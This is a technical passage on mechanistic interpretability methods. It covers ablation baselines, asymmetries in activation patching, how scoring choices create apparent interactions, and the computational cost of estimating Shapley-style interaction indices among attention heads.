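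Optimal ablation requires another choice, because the best constant for one component depends on which others are missing. An experimenter can tune the constants for A and B separately and reuse them in the joint ablation, or tune both again for the pair. If the score is the loss used for tuning, retuning can only reduce the joint damage. It doesn't change the single effects, so it can only lower the excess. Li and Janson consider it intractable to retune for every candidate circuit, so reusing one constant per component, as *MIB* does, is the practical option, and it gives the higher excess.

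### The off-distribution objection

The most common objection to ablation is that it puts the network in a state that never occurred during training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and it may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm caused by the replacement value, which can make the network treat the prompt as a different one or give later layers a combination of signals that no training text produced.

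Spoofing is a particular problem for measuring interactions because its effects need not add up across components. Suppose two heads both record which name occurred twice. Replacing one head's output with its output on another prompt makes the two records conflict, and this conflict may cause most of the measured effect. Replacing both outputs from the same prompt removes the conflict, so the joint effect can be smaller than the sum of the single effects. The excess is then negative, although one might expect heads with the same information to be redundant, which would make it positive. Spoofing can also produce a positive excess if the network works with either of two unfamiliar values but fails when it receives both.

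One option is to replace a component's output only with values from real prompts. Each value is then one the component actually produces, but the combination of values across components may still be unusual. Another option is optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps spoofing lowest. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the damage from optimal ablation for the median head or MLP was 11% of the damage from zero ablation, 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of the damage from resample ablation. By Li and Janson's definition, the rest of the damage from those three methods is spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

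The baseline also affected the assessment of whole circuits. With resample, mean or counterfactual ablation, automatically chosen IOI circuits no larger than the hand-built one did 84–85% less damage than it did, which makes the hand-built circuit look poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less. However, an optimal constant is chosen to limit damage, and the component may never produce that value. Optimal ablation also measures the best possible performance, which is not what everyone wants to know.

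A third reply is to accept the objection and narrow the claim. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies attention heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason. Mean-ablating either of the two groups of heads it compares lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50. It therefore used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test, and it treats a large drop as evidence only that the model depends on the heads when the alternative is switching them off completely. That is a fair reading of a single effect, but if one baseline separates two groups and another does not, the difference between the groups depends on the baseline, and a report should include both results.

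Interpreting a negative or positive excess needs at least as much care. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) compares dense models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs for each token. It calls zeroing heads "destructive" and acknowledges that the difference it found between them could reverse under another kind of ablation, which it did not test.

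### Corrupting a component and restoring it

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run into another, usually between a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it. Noising, also called counterfactual ablation, puts the corrupted output into the clean run to test whether the model needs the component. Denoising restores the clean output in the corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over other ablations in most situations, but warns that the two directions are not symmetric.

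Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) work out exactly how the two results differ. In a transformer, information can always get past a head, through the residual stream that enters its layer and through the other heads in that layer. They call these routes the bypass. Let Y(M, B) be the score when the component M and its bypass B are each clean (1) or corrupted (0), with later layers running as usual on what they receive. Then:

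- effect of corrupting M = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)
- effect of restoring M = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)
- INT = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) − Y(1,0) + Y(0,0)

INT is the first effect minus the second. It is a discrete derivative with two players, the component and its bypass, so it equals the negative of the ablation excess, INT = −E(M,B). A negative INT means the component matters less when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt.

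The table shows both effects for five heads in the IOI circuit, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. Ranks are out of all 144 heads, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Restoring (rank) | Corrupting (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
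| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 is the most important head when restored in the corrupted run, where it alone brings in the right name. It looks minor when corrupted in the clean run, because other parts of the network largely make up for its loss. Restoring head 9.6 and corrupting it both help the right answer, so its measured importance changes sign between the two tests.

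Heads 5.5 and 8.6 have the opposite pattern. They help the name movers attend to the right name, but neither original name appears in the corrupted prompt, so restoring these heads gives the name movers nothing to copy. A study that only restored components would miss both heads, and one that only corrupted components would rank head 9.6 among the most harmful in the model.

INT compares a head with everything that bypasses it, so it does not identify which other components the head interacts with. Backup heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 all have a negative INT, yet each has almost no excess with the three name movers, so mostly other components must be reducing their importance in the clean run. INT also requires two real prompts. It has no equivalent for mean ablation, because no prompt makes the whole network produce average outputs.

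### Why similar prompts hide the difference

To see what controls the size of INT, think of the effect of corrupting M as the total change in the score along the path from its clean output to its corrupted one. The effect of restoring M is the change along the same path with the bypass corrupted. The two differ only if moving the bypass changes the slope of the score along that path, and a change of slope is a second derivative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

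INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × max ‖∇²Ψ‖

δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and the bypass between the two prompts, and Ψ is the function that maps the residual stream at that point to the score. H is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs, and the maximum is the sharpest curvature in that region. INT is therefore zero if the component or the bypass does not change, or if the rest of the network responds linearly. When six heads were moved gradually towards their corrupted outputs, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

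This explains why the two directions agree on some tasks and not on others. The table gives the rank correlation between the two effects across all heads in a model.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
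| Greater-Than, year ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than, year ending changed to 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

High agreement does not make a corrupted prompt better. Swapping the two names leaves the second name in the sentence as the one that occurs twice, so the outputs of heads that encode its position change little. With this corruption, none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26, even by the effect of corrupting them. Using unrelated names instead reveals these heads and much larger interactions.

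The bound describes how an interaction scales but is a poor estimate of its actual size. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* derives a similar limit on curvature from a network's weights. In small trained transformers, that limit was roughly 650 to 2,400 times the largest curvature found by sampling. The paper also found no simple rule for predicting the sign of an interaction between two layers. The interaction depends on how the first layer's change reaches the second and how the second layer transforms it, which can't be determined from the effects of ablating each layer alone.

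The bound also shows a weakness in the common practice of testing methods on Tracr models, which are compiled from programs with known structure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs and found that INT was practically zero throughout 99 of them, because Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream. A method can therefore do well on these models without handling interactions.

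### How far the intervention goes

An experimenter can also weaken a component instead of removing it. Halving its output is the same as using half its normal value as the baseline, so it defines another v.

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, ablated rows of an MLP's output matrix in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained to fill in masked stretches of DNA. Each row produces one of the numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The score was the model's prediction loss on 256 stretches of human DNA. Setting one row in layer 9 to zero raised the loss by 0.0218, and setting another row in the same layer to zero raised it by 0.0064. Setting both to zero raised it by 2.0400, which is 2.01 more than the sum of the separate increases. When they halved the two rows instead, the excess was 0.05.

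If the loss curved evenly over the whole range, halving both changes would reduce the excess to about a quarter, or 0.50. The measured value is about a tenth of that, so most of the interaction appears only as the rows approach zero. This suggests a threshold or a general breakdown. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can push a model into "nonlinear failure regimes".

Breakdown does not explain all of the interaction, however. In models fitted with a term for each of ten rows and each of their 45 pairs, this pair had the largest pair term at both strengths. Adding the pair terms raised R² on held-out ablations from 0.52 to 0.89 with the rows at half strength and from 0.58 to 0.79 with the rows at zero. The evidence that these two rows interact is good, but the figure of 2.01 applies to one intervention and is not a fixed property of the pair.

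### The same heads under four scores

The score can create an interaction even when the components' contributions add exactly. Suppose the only possible answers are two names, and two heads each contribute 2 to a logit difference of 4. The probability of the right name is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference. It is 0.982 with both heads, 0.881 with one and 0.5 with neither. The table also shows a harder prompt, where other components bring the intact logit difference down to 0. Accuracy counts a tie as half right.

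| Score | Single loss, d = 4 | Joint loss, d = 4 | E, d = 4 | Single loss, d = 0 | Joint loss, d = 0 | E, d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.101 | 0.482 | +0.280 | 0.381 | 0.482 | −0.280 |
| Log-probability | 0.109 | 0.675 | +0.457 | 1.434 | 3.325 | +0.457 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When the score is probability, the two heads look redundant on the easy prompt and serially dependent on the hard one. The probability curve is nearly flat when the model is confident, so on the easy prompt the first removal lowers the probability only a little and the second lowers it a lot. On the hard prompt, the first removal causes most of the drop, leaving little probability for the second to reduce.

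Log-probability, by contrast, is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, and its curve bends the same way everywhere. With two possible answers, two heads that both help the correct one therefore always have a positive excess, even when their effects on the logits add. A positive excess in loss is thus weak evidence of redundancy unless the excess is also positive in logits. The DNABERT-2 excess is measured in loss, so some of it may come from this curvature.

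These interactions are real in that accuracy falls more than expected after the second removal. But they arise when the model converts logits into an answer and are not evidence that the two heads work together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* reports that most patching effects are additive in logits, and advises using several scores, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in logits.

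Changing the score can also change which parts of a prompt seem to matter. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to locate where the model recalls facts. For one kind of corruption, the relative effect it measured at the subject's last token was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using logit difference. For another, the values were 1.74 and 0.77. The paper also warns that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. In a corrupted run, the right answer's probability may already be close to zero, which leaves it little room to fall.

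Some interactions remain on any score that rises whenever the original one does. In the three-head example, removing A or B alone still has zero effect, and removing both still has an effect above zero.

Tzanakakis and colleagues found a clear case of this kind in the small language model SmolLM2-1.7B. Zeroing one MLP row raised the loss by 287.2%, zeroing another in the same layer raised it by 2.2%, and zeroing both raised it by only 2.1%. Zeroing the first row therefore has a large effect when the second is intact but almost no effect when the second is already zeroed, and no rescaling of the loss can make those two effects equal. A failure to restore the weights between runs could produce such a result, so they repeated the experiment with separately written code and in both orders. They got the same figures, but they do not know what causes the effect.

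### Averages over prompts

For both logit difference and accuracy, the excess of the average score equals the average of the excesses on individual prompts. But the excess in accuracy depends on how close the prompts are to the decision boundary, even when the heads contribute the same amount to the logit difference. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the logit difference on every prompt. If the intact differences are spread evenly between 0 and 4, removing one head makes a quarter of the answers wrong and removing both makes half of them wrong, so accuracy looks additive. If every prompt has an intact difference of 1.5, removing one head changes no answers and removing both makes all of them wrong, so the excess is 1.

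The average excess can also be near zero because redundancy on some prompts cancels out dependence on others. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the effect of restoring the head had a standard deviation across prompts larger than its average.

Accuracy can also miss a head's effect when the score is near 0% or 100%. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on simple addition, where it scored 0%, and on copying a repeated sequence of words, where it scored 99.5%. Accuracy on addition could not fall any further, and on copying, a head could lose much of its contribution without changing any answers. Log-probability still varied on both tasks, although its own curve can create an excess.

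### What a study of interactions should report

- **What exactly the code removes.** GPT-2 joins the outputs of the heads in a layer and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice *after* this mixing, which removes a little of every head. Its effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. An excess measured this way would not describe any pair of heads.
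- **The baseline in full.** This includes the reference prompts, whether the replacements for two components come from the same prompt, and whether the experimenter retuned any constants for the joint ablation.
- **All four scores.** With the intact score, the two single ablations and the joint ablation, readers can calculate the excess under either sign convention and see whether a score was close to its limit.
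- **A second baseline and a weaker intervention.** If the sign of the excess changes, the study should say so and limit its claim to the baseline it used. If only the size changes, the claim that the components interact is safer than any particular figure.
- **A second score.** At least one should be close to linear in logits, such as the logit difference. An excess that appears only in probability, loss or accuracy may come from the score.
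- **The spread across prompts.** A histogram of the excess, or separate results for each template, would show whether the average hides opposite interactions.
- **Fresh prompts and matched controls.** Huang chose five heads on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. But a larger rerun gave no good evidence that the effect was specific to copying (p = 0.274). A study of pairs could likewise compare their excess on fresh prompts with that of random pairs from the same layers with similar single effects.

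## The cost of estimating interactions

Once an experimenter has fixed the prompts, baseline and scoring method, every set S of working components has a definite score v(S). Calculating exact dividends, Shapley values or interaction indices for n components requires measuring all 2^n of these scores. In *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), running Llama-3.1-8B once over 120 questions with a chosen set of heads ablated took about 1.7 seconds. At that speed, an exact calculation takes about two hours for 12 heads and eleven months for 24. It is impossible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, so researchers estimate the indices from a sample of masks, where a mask is a choice of which components to ablate.

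### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders of switching components on, so the simplest estimate is an average over a random sample of orders:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Start with everything ablated and switch the components on one at a time, running the prompts after each step.
3. Record how much the score changed when each component came on.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the changes for each component.

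Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of orders m that guarantees a chosen accuracy:

m ≥ (R² / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

Here R is the width of the range of possible contributions, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. If the score is accuracy, contributions lie between −1 and 1, so R = 2. Estimating one head's Shapley value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 20,000 × ln 40, or about 74,000, orders. Each order gives an observation for every head but needs about 144 runs, so the total is 10.6 million runs, or seven months at 1.7 seconds each. Estimating all 144 values to within 0.01 at once, with the same confidence, takes about 173,000 orders.

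This is a worst case, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range. It must hold even for a head that adds 1 to the score in half of the orders and subtracts 1 in the other half. Most heads change the score very little in most orders. If the contributions have a standard deviation of σ, the usual normal approximation gives about 38,400 × σ² orders, or 384 when σ is 0.1. That figure assumes that the measured σ is accurate, but a small sample can miss rare large contributions. Empirical Bernstein bounds, which Ghorbani and Zou use, combine the measured variance with an allowance for the range. One standard version requires about 4,300 orders when σ is 0.1.

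Running each order together with its reverse improves the estimates without extra computation. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which gives a set and its complement the same score, and an odd part, which gives them opposite scores. In the even part, whatever a component adds in one order it subtracts in the reverse order, so this part contributes nothing to a Shapley value and pairing cancels it exactly. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this split to explain why many estimators do better when they evaluate each sampled set along with its complement. It then fits only terms for groups with an odd number of members. This works for Shapley values but can't estimate pairwise Shapley interactions, which depend entirely on the even part.

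### Why interactions take more runs

A pair's discrete derivative combines four scores, instead of the two for a single component. With accuracy as the score, it ranges from −2 to 2, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many observations, about 295,000. For a group of k components, the derivative combines 2^k scores.

Interactions are also often smaller than single effects. If an interaction is a fifth the size of a single effect, measuring it to the same relative precision increases the number of observations needed by a further factor of 25, or 100 in total. But some interactions do not shrink as groups get larger, as the example of three interchangeable heads showed.

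Each observation also takes more runs. Fumagalli and colleagues describe how to estimate the pairwise indices from random orders. For the Shapley interaction index, an order gives an observation only for pairs of components that are next to each other in it. Two given heads out of 144 are neighbours in one order out of 72 on average, so an average of one observation per pair takes about 20,600 runs. For the Shapley-Taylor index, every order gives an observation for every pair, but a single order takes 10,441 runs. A full pairwise ablation matrix takes the same number of runs and gives the excess of every pair in the intact model without sampling masks.

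Running every mask on the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, as it does for a pairwise matrix. Suppose each score has a standard deviation of σ across prompts, and any two of the four scores have a correlation of r on the same prompt. The variance of the derivative for one prompt is then

4σ² × (1 − r)

If each run used different prompts, the correlation r would be 0. With shared prompts and r = 0.9, the variance falls by 90%, so a tenth as many prompts give the same precision. The correlation is probably lower when one of the networks is heavily ablated, so sharing prompts likely helps estimates of the ablation excess more than estimates of indices that average over such networks.

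With a fixed set of prompts, v also becomes a fixed function of the mask, so the only sampling error in an index for those prompts comes from the choice of masks. Sampling more masks does not help determine whether the result holds for other prompts.

### Truncation and bandits

Ghorbani and Zou combined two shortcuts to estimate the Shapley values of thousands of image filters. In the first, called truncation, they removed filters from the intact network in a random order until performance fell below a threshold, then recorded a contribution of zero for every filter not yet removed. This made the calculation nearly ten times faster.

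The second shortcut borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to keep playing. Ghorbani and Zou wanted only to find the 100 filters with the highest values, so they kept a confidence interval for each filter and continued sampling only the filters whose interval contained the 100th-highest value. In SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 2,976 filters, plain sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples per filter. The bandit method took fewer than 10,000 for most filters, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling. The method reduces sampling little when many values lie close to the cut-off, and its estimates of values far from the cut-off are imprecise.

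Truncation needs more care with interactions than with Shapley values. In the three-head example, it leaves the Shapley values unchanged, because one removal in each order takes the score from 1 to 0 and the experimenter measures that drop before stopping. For pairs, it is safer to skip a discrete derivative only when the network scores 0 with both members of the pair and the other working components, T, all present. Skipping it whenever T alone scores 0 would set every pair interaction in the example to 0. This would miss the dependence between A and C when T is empty and the duplication between A and B when T contains only C, because both of these sets score 0.

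Even this rule assumes that a failed network will not recover as more components are ablated. In the IOI task, ablating the circuit takes the logit difference below zero, and ablating the other heads then raises it again, so a cut-off at zero would miss that rise.

Small scores below the cut-off cause a further bias, whose size depends on the index. With 144 heads, states in which at most a quarter of the heads outside the pair are working carry 44% of the weight in the pairwise Shapley-Taylor index, 25% in the Shapley interaction index, 16% in Faith-Shap and almost none in the Banzhaf index.

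### Using every run for every pair

Estimates based on orders use each run for only a few pairs. SHAP-IQ, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, rewrites an interaction index as a weighted sum of scores. For a given pair, a score's weight is positive if both members are on or both are off, and negative if only one is on. The size of the weight depends on the index and on how many components are on. A single masked run therefore updates the estimates for all 10,296 pairs. The estimates are unbiased for any index that satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms, and their spread across samples gives a measure of error.

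The disadvantage is that large positive and negative scores have to cancel. Suppose a network scores 0 with everything ablated and close to 1 under nearly every other mask, so there is almost no interaction. For the Banzhaf index, each random mask contributes about +4 or −4 to a pair's estimate. After 10,000 masks, the standard error is still 0.04.

SVARM-IQ, a successor from the same research group, reduces this problem by stratifying. It averages the scores separately for each number of working components and each on-off pattern of the pair before combining the averages. In the example, the averages are all close to 1, so they nearly cancel. But a pair among 144 heads has 572 of these averages, and a small sample of masks leaves many of them with few masks or none.

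An experimenter can also estimate interactions by regression. Faith-Shap is defined as the best weighted fit to the scores, so the experimenter can sample masks and fit the pair terms directly. KernelSHAP-IQ extends this to the Shapley interaction index. For 144 heads, a fit with all single and pair terms has 10,441 unknowns and, without further assumptions, needs at least that many different masks. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that a regression also has to estimate every interaction at once, even if the experimenter wants only a few.

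In May 2026, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced ProxySHAP, which combines a fitted model with a correction. It first trains a model made of decision trees to predict the score from the mask. The interactions of such a model can be computed exactly and quickly. Because the indices are linear,

interaction in the network = interaction in the fitted model + interaction in the errors

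A SHAP-IQ estimate of the last term can correct the fitted model. The model's errors are usually much smaller than the scores, so the terms that have to cancel in the estimate are smaller too.

The correction can still do more harm than good. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of a SHAP-IQ estimate for groups of k components is at most proportional to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks, where n is the number of players. For 144 heads, n^(k−1) is 144 for pairs and 20,736 for triples. They recommend the correction when there are fewer than 30 players or when the number of masks far exceeds n^(k−1). For medium-sized problems in their tests, that meant more than 10,000 masks. When they explained an image-and-text model with 60 to 72 players, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result.

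Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than KernelSHAP-IQ and ProxySPEX, often by a wide margin. Many of the models being explained were made of decision trees, which favours a tree-based method, but the advantage also held for other models. None of the tests used heads or neurons as players. Without the correction, two components that never occur together on a path through a tree get an estimated interaction of exactly 0, although they may have an interaction that the trees did not capture.

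### Sparse recovery

If only a few terms are large, far fewer runs than terms may be enough. The simplest version of this approach assumes that interactions are negligible and treats them all as noise. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* ablates random sets of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B and fits one effect per head with the lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. In one comparison, 100 random sets were enough to find five heads whose removal hurt GSM8K performance as much as removing the top five from 1,024 single ablations. But on average, 100 sets identified only one of the two heads with the largest single effects and a third of the top five.

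In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) search for interactions without listing every possible group. They use the Fourier expansion, where each term is an average over all on-off states, so noise averages out. They had earlier tried to recover Harsanyi dividends, but too much noise accumulated in the dividends for the method to work.

SPEX chooses masks so that the terms fall into 256 bins, and each bin gives only the sum of its terms. If few terms are large, most bins contain at most one large term. The method then repeats the runs with particular components flipped from on to off or from off to on. A term changes sign when an odd number of its components have flipped, so the pattern of sign changes identifies those components. Kang and colleagues designed the flips as an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over a noisy line.

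With Kang and colleagues' settings, which suit groups of up to about five members, estimating the interactions among 144 components would take roughly 27,500 runs, even though there are nearly 500 million groups of that size or smaller. The method fails when there are so many large terms that they share bins, or when those terms involve too many components for the code to handle. Kang and colleagues tested it on words and sentences in prompts, with up to about 1,000 players, but not on parts of networks.

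ProxySPEX cuts the number of runs by a factor of about ten by assuming a hierarchy, in which a group with a large term has subgroups with large terms. On film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one member from a leading group were also among the leading terms. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to randomly masked runs and computes the Fourier terms from the trees. A tree is built one split at a time, so it finds a pair easily if at least one member has an effect of its own. The trees did poorly in simulations where groups of five had large terms but their subgroups did not.

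Redundant components do not necessarily violate this assumption. In the three-head example, ablating A or B alone has no effect in the intact model, but each head's single term is 1/4 when averaged over all on-off states. Large redundant groups are harder because random masks rarely switch them off completely. If each head is on half the time, ten interchangeable heads are all off in only one mask out of 1,024.

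### ProxySPEX on attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups of 96 heads, leaving the rest of the model intact. For each group, they measured accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history under 5,000 random masks, which took about two and a half hours.

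Restricting the masks to three layers avoids much of the difficulty with failing networks. A typical mask removed half the heads in those layers, but these 48 heads were less than 5% of the model's total. However, the restriction meant that the experiment could not detect interactions between, for example, layers 2 and 15.

Butler and colleagues then used the fitted terms to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning. On the remaining 111 questions, models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than models pruned with the lasso, which used only single effects, at every pruning level and in every group of layers. They were also more accurate than the best of 5,000 random choices of heads. Each question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small gaps are weak evidence, but the consistent direction suggests that interactions matter when many heads in the same few layers are removed.

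Interactions matter less for finding a handful of critical heads. In the compressed-sensing paper's comparison, ProxySPEX searched layers 14–16 with 500 masks, and ablating the top five heads it found lowered GSM8K performance by 41.9 points. The compressed-sensing method, which is additive, used 300 masks over all 1,024 heads, and ablating the five it found lowered performance by 41.1 points. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its original budget, but it only had to search the layers that contain the two most important heads for the task.

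Butler and colleagues also divided the squared Fourier terms into single effects, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions, especially those within a layer, were much more prominent in the deeper layers. This is surprising because only about a third of the possible pairs in each group are within a layer, and heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs.

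Part of the within-layer interaction may come from the ablation itself. After setting heads to zero, Butler and colleagues multiplied the layer's remaining head outputs by 32 divided by the number of heads kept. With 16 heads left, the factor is 2. Ablating one more raises it to 2.13, which makes the outputs of the other 15 about 7% larger. The rescaling therefore makes heads in the same layer affect one another. It was the same for all three groups of layers, so it does not explain why the interaction grows with depth unless deeper layers are more sensitive to it. Measuring accuracy can also produce interactions, even when effects on the logits add. Repeating the experiment without the rescaling, and with a logit margin instead of accuracy, would test both explanations.

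### Recovering planted interactions

No one knows the true interactions in Llama, so Erramilli tested sparse recovery on the artificial system of 64 components described earlier, in which only four of the 2,080 possible single and pair terms are nonzero. Measuring each pair separately would take 2,016 runs. Erramilli instead changed many components at once and used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the term that best explains whatever the earlier terms do not. The method needed 64 measurements for smaller interventions and 72 for larger ones to meet the target of finding at least 99% of the planted pairs and reaching an R² of at least 0.95 on new interventions.

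A common rule of thumb for sparse recovery gives about 25 measurements, but the method needed nearly three times as many. Results also varied a lot when the budget was small. With 96 measurements and added noise, the method could still identify the right pairs even when the noise was high enough to make its predictions inaccurate.

The saving depends on very few terms mattering. Four out of 2,080 is an extreme case. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, all 36 measured pairs between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them had an excess clearly different from zero. If 100 of the 10,440 single and pair terms in GPT-2 small mattered, the rule of thumb would give about 460 measurements, or about 1,300 if it underestimated the number by a similar factor. That is still far fewer than 10,296, but a circuit with many weak interactions, or with important groups of three, could need many more.

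### Estimating interactions from curvature

An experimenter who can compute gradients has another option. One backward pass through the network gives the approximate effect of a small change to every component. A Hessian-vector product shows how all these effects would change if the network moved slightly in a chosen direction. If ablating i and j moves their outputs by d_i and d_j, then

E(i,j) ≈ −d_iᵀ H d_j

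where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score in the intact model. One product in the direction d_i therefore gives an estimate for every pair that includes i, and 144 products give the whole matrix for GPT-2 small. Each product costs a few times as much as an ordinary run.

In Erramilli's artificial system, 12 products were enough for the smaller interventions and 24 for the larger ones, plus one backward pass for the single effects. The fair baseline is the 64 products that would give every pair without assuming sparsity, so the saving was about three- to fivefold. The test also favoured the method, because the system's response was exactly quadratic, which made its second derivatives the same everywhere.

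Curvature can reveal backups that gradients miss. In the network q + (1 − q) × b from the proof by Gong and colleagues, the backup b has a gradient of zero in the intact state, but the mixed second derivative with respect to q and b is −1. The formula therefore correctly gives an excess of +1.

The derivative approximation fails when the network responds differently to a full ablation than to a small change. For the two heads whose summed output is clipped at 1, all the derivatives are zero, yet the excess under zero ablation is +1. In a real network, DNABERT-2, most of the interaction between the two rows appeared only close to full ablation. The approximation also requires a smooth score, so accuracy can't be used as the score. Fully ablating a few of the pairs with the largest estimates would show whether the approximation holds.

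### Methods compared

The run counts below are for 144 heads unless the table says otherwise.

| Method | Runs | Main assumption | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 2^144 | none | every term and index |
| Pairwise ablation matrix | 10,441 | the intact model is the state of interest | excess of every pair |
| Conditional co-ablation | 284 for a known group of three | the experimenter knows the first group | change in each head's effect |
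| Permutation sampling | up to 10.6 million; far fewer with low variance | sampled orders are typical | Shapley values |
| Truncation and bandits | roughly a hundredth of plain sampling for SqueezeNet | failed networks stay failed; only the top values matter | highest Shapley values |
| SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ | any number; error falls with its square root | scores are not too large relative to interactions | chosen interaction index |
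| Regression with all pairs | at least 10,441 | enough masks to separate all the terms | Faith-Shap or Shapley interactions |
| Lasso on single effects | 100–300 for 1,024 heads | few heads matter and their effects add | ranking of heads |
| SPEX | about 27,500 | few large terms, with up to about five members | large Fourier terms |
| ProxySPEX | 5,000 for 96 heads | large groups have large subgroups | large Fourier terms |
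| ProxySHAP (2026) | any number; not tested on heads | trees predict the scores well | chosen interaction index |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 64–72 for 64 artificial components | very few single and pair terms | those terms |
| Hessian-vector products | up to 144 products | smooth score with nearly constant curvature | approximate excess of every pair |

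## What a large interaction says about a shared bottleneck

A large interaction between two components, even one measured accurately, is by itself weak evidence that they share a bottleneck, meaning a part of the network through which both of their effects must pass. A bottleneck can produce a positive excess, a negative one or none, and networks without a bottleneck can produce the same numbers.

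### One bottleneck, any sign

Suppose two heads, A and B, each write 1 into a channel that outputs the sum, which is the score. Ablation sets a component's output to zero. The channel is a bottleneck because neither head has any other route to the score. Ablating either head lowers the score by 1 and ablating both lowers it by 2, so E(A,B) = 0. Ablating the channel lowers the score by 2, whether or not A is also ablated, so the excess for A and the channel is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1.

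If the channel can pass on at most 1, either head is enough for a full score. A and B then have an excess of +1, as two redundant parts would. If the channel instead passes on only what exceeds 1, both heads are necessary and the excess is −1.

Suppression also gives +1. Suppose a writer adds 2 to the score, and a later suppressor subtracts 1, but only when the writer is active. The score is 1 with both components, 0 without the writer, 2 without the suppressor and 0 with neither, so E = 1 − 1 − (−1) = +1.

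| Network | Pair | Separate effects | Joint effect | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel passes on the total | A and B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Channel passes on the total | A and the channel | 1, 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Channel capped at 1 | A and B | 0, 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Channel capped at 1 | A and the channel | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Channel passes on only the excess over 1 | A and B | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Suppression | writer and suppressor | 1, −1 | 1 | +1 |

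The uncapped channel and the suppressor are both linear, so an interaction does not require a non-linear network. When one component feeds a later one in a linear network,

E(earlier, later) = −(the part of the earlier component's effect that passes through the later one)

When part of an earlier component's effect passes through a later one, ablating either component removes that part, so adding their separate effects counts it twice. The excess, meaning the joint effect minus that sum, is therefore −1 when A contributes +1 through the channel, and +1 when the writer contributes −1 through the suppressor.

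If neither component feeds the other, as with two heads in the same layer, an excess requires a non-linear step somewhere after both. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the same for a component and the routes around it. In the few Tracr programs where they found interactions, these could arise only where a single operation combined two changed quantities, for example by comparing two counts.

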